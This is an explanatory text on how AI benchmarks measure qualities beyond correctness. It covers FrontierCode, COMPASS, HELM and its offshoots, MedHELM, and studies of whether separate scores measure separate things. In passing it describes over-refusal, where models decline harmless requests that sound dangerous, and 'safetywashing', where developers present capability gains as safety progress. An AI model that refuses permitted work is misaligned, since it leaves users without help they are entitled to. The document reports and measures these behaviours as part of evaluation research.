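Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, adds such criteria in its benchmark FrontierCode. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark checks whether a change solves the problem, avoids breaking anything else, passes the project's build and style checks, includes good tests, touches only what it needs to, and is well designed and readable.

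Several of these checks need no LLM judge. For example, graders check whether an agent's tests are useful by running them on the old, broken code. The tests should fail, since a test that passes on broken code doesn't detect the fault. An LLM judge assesses readability and design.

The maintainers who wrote the tasks divided their criteria into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and less important points of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

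Code can produce the right output and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainer. In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way today, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will reach the file. The maintainer had made this problem a blocker.

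Cognition released a harder second version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task on it, and its tasks have 43% more blockers than those in the first version.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Drop from version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
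| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 points |

The new tasks have stricter quality standards and are also bigger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, so the table doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the drop. The 45.5% score includes partial credit for quality, so it isn't the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

The group of criteria that Cognition calls "thoroughness" belongs under correctness. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighboring part that they don't mention. An agent that repairs only the first part has followed the instructions but left the software broken. Evaluators can test for this with ordinary unit tests if they define the task as removing the bug. The warning function is different because its fault is in the design.

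The scores warrant caution. Cognition sells a coding agent and has its own model on the leaderboard, although that model is well behind the leaders at 23.9%. The company also keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but this makes the tasks hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page carries the label "Not enough info".

### Speed and readability

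FrontierCode combines its criteria into one number, whereas *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) keeps its criteria separate. *COMPASS* used 50 problems from programming contests held by Codility, a company that tests programmers, and had three models solve each problem 64 times in Python.

Correctness was the percentage of ordinary tests a solution passed, and efficiency was the percentage it passed on very large inputs with strict time limits. For a list of 1,000 items, a brute-force method whose work grows with the cube of the list's length needs about a billion steps, while a good sorting method needs around 10,000. On a short list, both finish almost instantly and get full marks. The team measured quality with a commercial program that checks for tangled logic, overlong functions, poor names and similar faults.

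| Model | Correctness | Efficiency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.2 | 35.4 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 85.4 | 93.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 95.6 | 93.0 | 89.2 |

Claude Opus 4's median scores, 100 for correctness and 22.2 for efficiency, are more striking than these averages. Many of its slow solutions would have received a perfect score on a benchmark with only the ordinary tests. The model o4-mini-high scored highest for correctness and efficiency but lowest for quality, though the gap was small.

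Across all solutions, correctness had a correlation of 0.66 with efficiency but only 0.09 with quality, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This suggests that a correctness score is almost no guide to how readable the code is. But the three models' average quality scores lie within four points of one another, and so little variation tends to weaken any correlation. The quality scores may also be too generous. They averaged around 90, even though about two thirds or more of each model's solutions contained functions with several separate chunks of nested logic, which make code harder to read.

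Meaden and colleagues measure efficiency with pass-or-fail tests, so a benchmark designer could make it part of correctness by adding large inputs and a time limit. Reporting efficiency separately is still useful, because a developer who sees 72 for correctness and 35 for efficiency knows what to fix. Readability is a separate quality, and contest problems are poorly suited to measuring it because nobody has to maintain the solutions.

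### When a person asks the questions

All of these evaluations score what a model produces on its own. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of how members of the public use models to make medical decisions. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios in which someone falls ill. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in a control group, any source they liked.

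The team also gave the scenarios straight to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Anyone who saw only the left-hand column would have expected the models to help a lot, at least with naming the condition.

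The conversations show that knowledge got lost both before and after the model gave its advice. Many people left out important symptoms, which a model can't take into account unless it asks about them. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of the conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions.

A version of the test with another language model as the patient didn't predict these failures. That is a problem for proposals like the one by Saxon's team to test an airline's chatbot on simulated customers. A simulated customer may describe the issue more clearly than a real one and understand the reply better.

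The participants weren't ill, and people in pain or afraid for a child might ask their questions more or less carefully. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Neither the trial nor a higher exam score can show how well people would do with today's models.

Correctness was the right criterion in this trial. Doctors had supplied reference answers for the conditions and the levels of care, and the researchers scored people and models against them. The task in the usual medical benchmark is too narrow, because it starts with a complete description of the case and ends with the model's reply. For a model that the public will use, evaluators should start with what a patient thinks to mention and score what the patient decides to do.

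## How HELM measures seven qualities at once

HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores models on the same seven qualities in nearly every scenario. Narrower fixes, such as penalizing wrong guesses on a quiz or checking readability in a coding test, each improve only one kind of benchmark. Liang and colleagues published HELM in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The models they tested are long out of date, so the results are now only of historical interest. The original design is still worth studying in detail because later versions kept only parts of it.

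### Choosing the scenarios and the qualities

Liang's team first listed what someone might want to test and then chose part of that list, so readers can see what HELM leaves out. Readers can't see this in a benchmark that starts from whatever datasets are available.

A scenario in HELM combines a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers the kind of text, its date, and who wrote it or whom it describes. HELM took its tasks from the subject areas of a large conference on language technology and kept those that ordinary users encounter directly: answering questions, searching, summarizing, judging whether a review is positive, and detecting abusive comments. A mixed set of small classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' queries, represents everything else.

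The team collected 32 qualities from the calls for papers of AI conferences, ranging from accuracy and privacy to creativity and emotional intelligence. It then kept those that an outsider can measure by sending text to a model and examining what comes back. It dropped privacy because measuring it requires knowing how the developer built the model. It also dropped maintainability, which depends on the software around the model, and user experience, which depends on the social setting. Seven qualities remained: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

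These seven are therefore the qualities that were easiest to measure from outside, not necessarily the most important ones. A hospital may care much more about privacy than about toxicity, but HELM's core scores don't cover privacy.

HELM measures 98 of the 112 possible combinations of 16 core scenarios and seven qualities. Eight of the 14 missing combinations come from four multiple-choice tests, where the model writes no free text that could be biased or toxic. The other six come from the two summarization scenarios, which have no scores for calibration, robustness or fairness. The team doubted, for example, that altering a long text would give a valid test of the summary. Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted books.

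Liang and colleagues also listed what they thought HELM should add. HELM had no scenarios from customer service, finance, education or clinical medicine, and all of its scenarios were in English. It didn't measure whether a model can show where its information came from. The team singled out copywriting as a new use that companies were already selling and researchers had yet to evaluate. HELM had no task close to writing product descriptions, for example.

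### The same prompts for 30 models

Before HELM, developers mostly tested their models on different datasets. The average model had published results for only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and the original papers on Google's T5 and one of Anthropic's models had no datasets in common. HELM tested 30 models from 12 organizations and raised the average to 96%.

A typical HELM prompt contains a short instruction, five solved examples and the item itself. Every model gets the same five examples for every item in a scenario. The team ran each test three times, with a different set of examples each time, on up to 1,000 items per scenario. This came to 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones.

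Repeating the runs showed that a model's score can depend heavily on the examples in its prompt. On questions from Google searches, OpenAI's davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with three different sets of examples. Its developer could have published any of these as the model's score. Giving every model the same prompts prevents developers from picking the best score, but it can still favor some models, as it did on OpenBookQA.

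### Accuracy and calibration

In HELM, accuracy means whichever standard measure of correctness suits the scenario. Multiple-choice tests use exact match. Many question-answering tests use F1, which gives partial credit for words that the answer shares with the reference. On one of the search tests, the score is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage (0.33 for third place), or 0 if that passage isn't in the top ten. For summaries, HELM counts the two-word sequences that also occur in a reference summary.

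All of these are averages over items, so a model can score well overall and still do badly for a small group of users.

To measure calibration, HELM takes a model's confidence from the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. It sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into ten groups of equal size, called bins, and calculates the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |pᵢ − aᵢ|

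Here n is the number of answers, nᵢ is the number in bin i, pᵢ is the average confidence in that bin, and aᵢ is the share of its answers that are right. An invented example with ten answers and two bins shows how the formula works.

| Bin | Confidence in each answer | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most confident answers | 95%, 92%, 90%, 88%, 85% | 90% | 3 of 5 = 60% | 30 points |
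| Five least confident answers | 60%, 55%, 50%, 45%, 40% | 50% | 3 of 5 = 60% | 10 points |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. The formula uses absolute values so that these two faults don't partly cancel out.

A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence isn't useful. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 60%, its error would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. HELM therefore also reports accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, and the average accuracy over all possible cutoffs. A model can do well on these measures even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as it is more confident about the answers it gets right.

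All of this requires access to the model's probabilities. Even in 2022, these were unavailable for five of the 30 models on tests such as HellaSwag.

### Robustness and fairness

Users make typing errors, and a good model should cope with them. To measure robustness, HELM alters each item without changing its meaning. It puts the text in lower case, contracts phrases such as "it is", replaces some words with common misspellings and adds extra spaces. An invented question about the lantern, "How long does the lantern shine before it is empty?", might become "how long does teh lantern  shine befor it's   empty?"

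The model answers both versions, and only the worse result counts:

Robustness = (1/n) Σ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

The function m scores an answer against the reference yᵢ, and each Tⱼ turns item xᵢ into one of its versions. The original is always one of the versions, so robustness can't be higher than accuracy. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 clean questions correctly and 68 of the misspelled ones, but gets both versions right for only 60. Its accuracy is 70%, but its robustness is 60% rather than 68%, because a question counts as wrong if the model misses either version.

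A model could pass this test by ignoring most of the text. HELM therefore has a second robustness test, in which a person edits the item so that the correct answer changes. For example, a small edit might turn a favorable film review into a hostile one. These items take a lot of work to write, and HELM had them for only two scenarios.

HELM measures fairness mainly with the same worst-case procedure but different alterations. It replaces Standard American English words with African American English equivalents, or changes the gender or apparent race of the people in the text. If "he" becomes "she" in a question, the reference answer changes too. The team acknowledges that swapping words is a crude imitation of a dialect. They expected the method to exaggerate differences between groups, and preferred that to missing them.

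Some datasets record who wrote each text, so HELM can compare groups directly. One test measures how well a model predicts tweets, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Meta's OPT, the best model on this test, scored 1.506 on tweets in White English and 2.114 on tweets in African American English, about 40% higher. Every model did worse on the tweets in African American English. This is stronger evidence of unequal performance than the word swaps because real people wrote both sets of tweets.

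### Bias, toxicity and efficiency

Fairness in HELM concerns how accurate a model is for different groups, while bias concerns whom the model writes about. HELM counts words such as "she", "mother", "he" and "uncle" in a model's outputs and compares each group's share with an even split:

Bias = ½ Σ |observed share − even share|

Liang and colleagues illustrate this with four short outputs that contain five male words and two female ones. The shares are 5/7 and 2/7, so the bias is ½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|) = 0.214. If every gendered word were male, the bias would be 0.5, the maximum. A second measure uses only outputs that mention a particular profession. In the same example, the outputs that mention a mathematician contain three male words and one female, which gives 0.25. HELM averages this figure over a long list of professions.

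HELM's bias metrics are among its weakest. They treat an even split of mentions between groups as ideal, which is the wrong target for a summary of an article about two brothers. To measure racial bias, HELM counts surnames from lists for only three groups, White, Hispanic and Asian, and "Jackson" and "Williams" both count as White. The maximum bias score for three groups is 0.667, and a model gets it if only one listed surname appears across all its outputs. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films, all but three models scored exactly 0.667. The team notes that models rarely used the listed names there and admits that the validity of its bias measures is largely unverified.

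To measure toxicity, HELM runs every output through the Perspective API, an automated classifier of abusive text, and reports the share of outputs that the classifier gives at least a 0.5 probability of being toxic. The classifier has well-known flaws, but the team chose it over newer ones because its flaws had been studied more closely.

Efficiency has two parts. For training, HELM estimates the energy used:

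energy = number of chips × power per chip × hours × overhead

Meta trained OPT on 992 chips for 33 days. At 0.4 kilowatts each, with 10% added for cooling and other overhead, this comes to about 346 megawatt-hours. Multiplying by the carbon intensity of the local electricity gives about 127 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These are rough estimates, since developers often publish only some of the figures.

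HELM also measures how long a model takes to respond. A customer's waiting time depends partly on the provider's chips and on how many other people are using the service. HELM therefore reports one runtime on the provider's own hardware, excluding delays from other traffic. When a model's architecture is public, HELM also estimates its runtime on standard hardware, so that a slow model doesn't look fast merely because its provider has better machines.

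### What the extra scores revealed

TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, with 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% when HELM counted the worse of the clean and misspelled versions. Someone choosing a model by accuracy alone would have missed this drop. The result seems to conflict with the paper's more detailed discussion of question answering, where Liang and colleagues write that none of the most accurate models had an especially large drop.

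Other models fell on other tests:

| Model and test | Alteration | Accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNLG v2, questions about stories | Typos and spacing | 72.6% | 38.9% |
| text-davinci-002, mixed classification jobs | Dialect, race or gender | 66.7% | 40.0% |
| GLM, film reviews | Edits that change the answer | 95.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-J, yes-or-no questions | Edits that change the answer | 55% | 3.6% |

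GLM, from Tsinghua University, lost only 1.7 points on the film reviews when they were altered with typos. The larger loss in the table suggests that automatically added typos are too mild a test. GPT-J's 3.6% means its answer hardly ever changed when it should have.

Worst-case scores are hard to interpret when a model is guessing. OPT was right about half the time when it had to say whether comments from news sites were toxic, which is no better than chance. Its accuracy was similar for comments that mention White people (50.8%) and comments that mention Black people (51.3%). When HELM added typos, the score for comments that mention White people fell to 24.3%. A model that guessed at random on each version would be right on both about a quarter of the time, so this drop is little evidence that typos affected OPT's answers. The score for comments that mention Black people fell to 8.8%,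 far below what random guessing would produce, so the typos must have changed most of OPT's correct answers on those comments.

The relation between calibration and accuracy varied from test to test. On OpenBookQA, more accurate models were better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, more accurate models had larger calibration errors, with a correlation above 0.85. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model on HellaSwag, at 81.5%, and had a calibration error of 0.286. Since two fairly similar multiple-choice tests gave opposite results, a model's calibration can't be inferred from its accuracy alone.

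BBQ, a test of social bias, was one of the additional scenarios. Some of its questions are ambiguous, meaning that the text doesn't contain the answer. In an invented example, a man and a woman both apply for a job, and the model must say which of them is bad at math. The correct response is that there isn't enough information to tell. Only three models scored above 40% on BBQ overall: text-davinci-002 with 89.5%, T0++ with 48.4% and TNLG v2 with 44.9%. These were also the only models whose errors on ambiguous questions leaned toward common social stereotypes, while the errors of all the others leaned the other way.

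The finding is a good reason to measure more than accuracy, but three models are too few to show that more accurate models tend to be more biased. The three also differed a lot in accuracy, and the pattern was much less clear on questions whose answers were in the text.

HELM's fairness and bias scores also tended to disagree, despite their similar names. Models with better fairness scores tended to mention men and women less evenly, with an average correlation above 0.5. The toxicity rankings also differed from the gender bias rankings. T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but one of the three least gender-biased, while davinci was one of the less toxic models but among the four most gender-biased.

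Toxic outputs were rare in the core scenarios, usually below 1%, but the rate depended heavily on the prompt. YaLM, from the Russian company Yandex, produced toxic text in 15.7% of its continuations of toxic prompts, compared with 2.8% for other prompts. A model's low rate on news summaries is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave as a chatbot when strangers try to provoke it.

Within one developer's family of models, larger ones were more accurate but less efficient to run. Across all 30 models, however, the team found no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency.

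Robustness and fairness scores correlated very closely with accuracy across models, despite the exceptions in the table. This was the result that mattered most for HELM's future. The team attributes the correlation partly to its choice of metrics, which makes sense because both are accuracy scores with a stricter rule for earning credit.

### HELM Lite

In December 2023, the team released a smaller benchmark. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues describe the original as elegant and comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". The new version has nine tests of ability, including new ones in medicine, law and translation. It uses one run instead of three and one accuracy metric per test. It ranks models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins.

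The announcement explains some of the cuts more fully than others:

| Quality | Stated reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Robustness and fairness | The simple metrics in the original HELM tracked accuracy |
| Calibration | Many newer models don't reveal their probabilities |
| Bias and toxicity | No separate reason, but HELM Lite covers only capabilities, and a safety benchmark was to follow |
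| Efficiency | None, though it plays no part in the ranking |

Cost was probably also a reason for dropping the altered items, because every model has to answer each one as an extra question. This is an inference, since Liang and colleagues cite cost for removing the search test but only correlation for removing robustness and fairness.

If robustness tracks accuracy across models, leaving it out will seldom change a ranking much. But someone about to use a particular model still needs to know how robust it is, because it could be the one that loses 34 points when users make typing errors. The correlation also came from the 30 models of 2022, and it may not hold for the largely new set that HELM Lite tested.

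HELM dropped calibration because companies had stopped showing outsiders the probabilities needed to measure it. The team could have asked models to state their confidence in words, as Damani and colleagues later did in training, although stated confidence may differ from internal probability. HELM's original rule was to keep whatever an outsider could measure, so a company can remove a criterion from the benchmark by changing what its service returns.

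The single remaining score still mixed different qualities. Chat models often wrapped a correct answer in extra words, and HELM Lite marked some of these answers wrong. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4, which the team attributes to the newer model's weaker grasp of the instructions. Penalizing extra words makes sense if another program will read the output, but it makes the score a poor measure of what the model knows.

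### Later leaderboards

HELM dropped most of its metrics but kept its standard conditions, which remained useful. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives an example of the problem these conditions address. Google had compared its Gemini Ultra model with GPT-4 on MMLU, but used a more elaborate prompting method for Gemini. Gemini scored 90.04% with that method and 83.7% with the ordinary method, which Google's comparison used for GPT-4.

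HELM Capabilities, a later leaderboard for general ability, ranks models by their mean score. *HELM Arabic*, by Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, does the same with seven benchmarks. Most test knowledge or language, but one, AraTrust, tests safety with harmful requests and with harmless ones that contain sensitive words. The ranking therefore averages a model's safety score with its results on school exams.

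This reverses an important part of the original design. In 2022 the team criticized other benchmarks for measuring qualities such as toxicity only on special datasets, and measured these qualities on the same tasks as accuracy. A model that refuses harmful requests in AraTrust could still write something offensive while answering an exam question, and HELM Arabic wouldn't record it.

HELM Arabic also has a possible conflict of interest, because CRFM produced it with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model ranked first. All requests and responses are public, so outsiders can check the result. In June 2026 Mai and colleagues fixed a bug that had left the passage out of some reading questions in two of the seven benchmarks. The fix changed some scores slightly.

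HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will fix significant bugs when they have time, and outsiders may still contribute widely used models and tests to the software. The leaderboards will get no new results. The policy gives no reason for the change, though it cites a lack of capacity as the reason the maintainers no longer support research collaborations. The change does not imply a judgment on multi-criteria evaluation, because HELM's leaderboards had already returned largely to single scores, and the software can still measure bias, toxicity and efficiency for anyone who runs it.

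### What clinicians decided in MedHELM

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) consulted clinicians for *MedHELM*, an offshoot of HELM. They wanted a medical benchmark that covers more than exam questions, on which models were already scoring around 99%.

MedHELM started with tasks from a published review and, with one clinician's help, sorted them into a draft list of 98. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties judged how well the list matched their work, rating its coverage 4.21 out of 5 on average and writing 107 comments. The final list has 121 tasks, from checking drug interactions to explaining insurance bills. MedHELM matched the list's 22 subcategories with 35 benchmarks, 13 of them new, including some for office work such as scheduling and sorting referrals.

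The clinicians decided what to test, but the team decided how to judge the answers and fixed a metric for each benchmark in advance. For most of the 13 benchmarks with free-text answers, three language models each grade every response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity, criteria the team took from earlier research. The score is the average of the nine grades. In one benchmark, where the model reorganizes a care plan, "structure" replaces "completeness". The team didn't ask the clinicians whether they would use the same three criteria to judge a discharge note and a message to a worried patient.

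The grades may be unreliable. On 56 test cases, the three judges' agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the judges can stand in for clinicians. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and on clinical notes alone, the judges agreed with clinicians less (0.31) than a simple count of overlapping words did (0.45). All three judges were also among the nine models being compared.

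The mixture of metrics also makes the main finding hard to interpret. Models scored highest on communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89) and writing notes (0.74 to 0.85), and lowest on administration (0.53 to 0.63). The first two categories consist largely of free text, which the judges grade, while other benchmarks require an exact answer, so some of the difference may come from lenient judges.

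Grading several qualities was also expensive. By the team's upper estimate, running GPT-4o mini on all 35 benchmarks cost $39, and having the judges grade its free-text answers cost $766. The team still thinks the grading should be more detailed and suggests writing a separate rubric for each item, particularly for medical tasks that depend on context and have no reference answer.

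## Whether separate scores measure separate things

A long list of scores can be one measurement repeated. A cook who weighs a bag of flour in grams and again in ounces gets two numbers but learns only one thing. HELM Lite omits HELM's robustness and fairness scores because they tracked accuracy. If other criteria behave this way, an evaluation with seven scores takes more work than one with a single score and gives readers little more information.

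### Convergent and discriminant validity

Researchers can check whether tests repeat the same information by comparing how they rank the same models. Tests of the same concept should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity, and tests of different concepts should agree less, which they call discriminant validity. For example, a new thermometer should agree more closely with an old one than with a barometer.

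The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. This table gives invented correlations between four tests:

| | Reasoning A | Reasoning B | Bias A | Bias B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning A | 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning B | 0.85 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
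| Bias A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Bias B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1 |

The two reasoning tests agree well with each other but only weakly with Bias A, as expected if Bias A measures something else. Bias B ranks models almost as the reasoning tests do and has little in common with Bias A, so it probably measures mostly reasoning, despite its name.

A low correlation is harder to interpret than a high one. Bias A might measure a separate quality, or its scores might be mostly noise, which would also make the correlation low. The two bias tests may also be based on different definitions of "bias".

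### Early signs of a general ability

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed HELM's results for 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain these correlations. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word, accounted for 82% of the differences among models. The 27 scores therefore measured far fewer than 27 separate things, though more than one.

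BBQ, HELM's test of social bias, fell under the reasoning factor, along with the math problems. The team suggests that models need to reason to answer BBQ's questions, rather than rely on what they remember. However, 29 models is a small sample for factor analysis and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, so the exact number of factors is uncertain.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and calculated the weighted combination of those scores that best captured the differences among models. This combined score accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then correlated it with the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

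MT-Bench, which some researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.787 with the capability score, higher than the average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper.

The team worries that a developer could train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise along with all its other scores, and advertise the result as safety research. They call this safetywashing. The larger model may be safer, since it probably makes fewer careless mistakes. But no one can tell from a score that rises with capability whether the developer's safety work had any effect.

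### A check on 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both kinds of validity across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured. Four groups cover capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and seven cover safety (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behavior and bias).

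The team excluded four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one. It excluded another four because the rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format. One of these, bAbI, had instructions to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong. These exclusions left 48 benchmarks.

Scores on a reasoning benchmark agreed with scores on a knowledge benchmark about as well as with scores on another reasoning benchmark, so the scores did not separate the two capabilities. Of the four capabilities, only summarization could be distinguished from the others.

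Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Correlations between benchmarks with the same label, whether refusal, safety detection or bias, were often close to zero or negative. Developers who choose different bias tests may therefore get quite different rankings.

Desai and colleagues also checked individual answers, since two benchmarks can produce similar rankings for different reasons. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gave every language model a single ability and another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used both statistical models to predict which held-out answers were right, and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random right answer is ranked above a random wrong one. If separate abilities raise AUC a lot, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

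| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Refusal and over-refusal were the clearest case of two scores that aren't interchangeable. A refusal benchmark contains harmful requests that the model should decline, while an over-refusal benchmark contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42, because a general tendency to refuse raises one score and lowers the other. An evaluator still needs both, since a model that declined every request would get full marks on the refusal benchmark.

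The scoring method also affected the rankings. For benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the team tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring method better predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed. Using an LLM judge for both benchmarks strongly predicted agreement, with a coefficient of 0.53, while the coefficient for a shared concept was −0.06. Rescoring four benchmarks with a different judge left this result almost unchanged.

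This finding is weaker than it sounds because it rests heavily on one multiple-choice test. All the judged benchmarks in that comparison measure refusal, and this test is the only refusal benchmark that doesn't use a judge, so the scoring method and the concept overlap almost completely. The test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the judged refusal tests. When the team distinguished three scoring formats instead of two, a shared concept helped predict agreement between benchmarks, though about half as much as a shared format.

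The bias benchmarks offer better evidence that a test's design affects its scores. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, two tests of gender bias should agree more than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. The team found that the gender and race scores agreed more, with an average correlation 0.72 higher.

BBQ accuracy again tracked reasoning. Its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring the sign, was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model that picks a person on one of BBQ's ambiguous questions may be biased, or it may reason badly. This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

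Most of the results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. Capability and safety benchmarks differed in how well benchmarks with the same label agreed, and this difference was larger among the newer models. But all the tasks were single exchanges, so the results may not apply to agents.

Desai and colleagues don't treat disagreement among safety benchmarks as proof that the tests are bad. A concept can have several dimensions that don't correlate. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs such as pulse and breathing, which don't have to correlate for the score to be useful. "Bias" may be such a concept, in which case averaging the correlations between bias tests reveals little about any one of them. The analysis also doesn't control for general ability, which could make tests of different capabilities agree.

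### General ability and model size

General ability makes it hard to tell whether two scores measure the same thing, because more capable models can do better on both even when the scores measure different things. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because older children are taller and know more words, but measuring height doesn't test vocabulary.

For language models, size plays a similar role to age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analyzes results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of mostly open models. Ordinary factor analysis of these results finds a dominant factor that mostly reflects model size. This factor disappears in the thesis's proposed statistical model, where size affects a few hidden capabilities and those capabilities affect the scores, with some measurement error. The new model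 also predicts scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that extracts capabilities from scores without allowing for measurement error. Size therefore probably explains some of the agreement between tests of different capabilities, and distinct capabilities may remain once researchers account for it.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, offer a quick way to estimate how much repetition a set of scores contains. Their method splits the differences among models into independent patterns, each of which accounts for a share λ of the variation. They calculate the effective dimensionality as

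ED = 1 / Σ λᵢ²

If one pattern accounts for everything, ED is 1. If four patterns account for a quarter each, ED is 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4.

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard gives each model six scores. Across 4,576 models, the largest pattern in these scores accounts for 75.6% of the variation. If the other five patterns shared the rest equally, ED would be 1 / (0.756² + 5 × 0.049²), or about 1.7, which is the figure Sha and Zhao report. The six scores therefore contain less variety than two unrelated scores would.

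Much of the overlap comes from two of the six tests. Scores on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, have a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as word limits, changes it by 0.30, more than removing any other test.

The number of categories in a benchmark is a poor guide to its breadth. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but their scores rank models so similarly that their ED is 1.1. BFCL, a test of how well models use software tools, has 20 categories that fall into seven groups, and one group tests the same simple skill in Python, Java and JavaScript. BigCodeBench tests only practical coding but has an ED of 29.

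These figures are best used for comparisons. Sha and Zhao treat ED as an upper limit because scoring answers as pass or fail inflates it. Only eight or nine of BigCodeBench's dimensions stood out from randomly shuffled data, and only two or three were reliable across samples of models. ED also depends on the models tested, and it can't show whether a separate dimension is a useful quality or a quirk of the test.

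### How an LLM judge can blur criteria

Scores can also overlap because of the halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression influences each grade. A judge who likes the shop's lantern description might give it a 4 for accuracy, clarity and persuasiveness alike, so that all three grades reflect the same opinion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) gives fluency and relevance as an example of qualities that LLM judges often confuse. MedHELM averages its judges' grades for accuracy, completeness and clarity, so a general impression could count three times.

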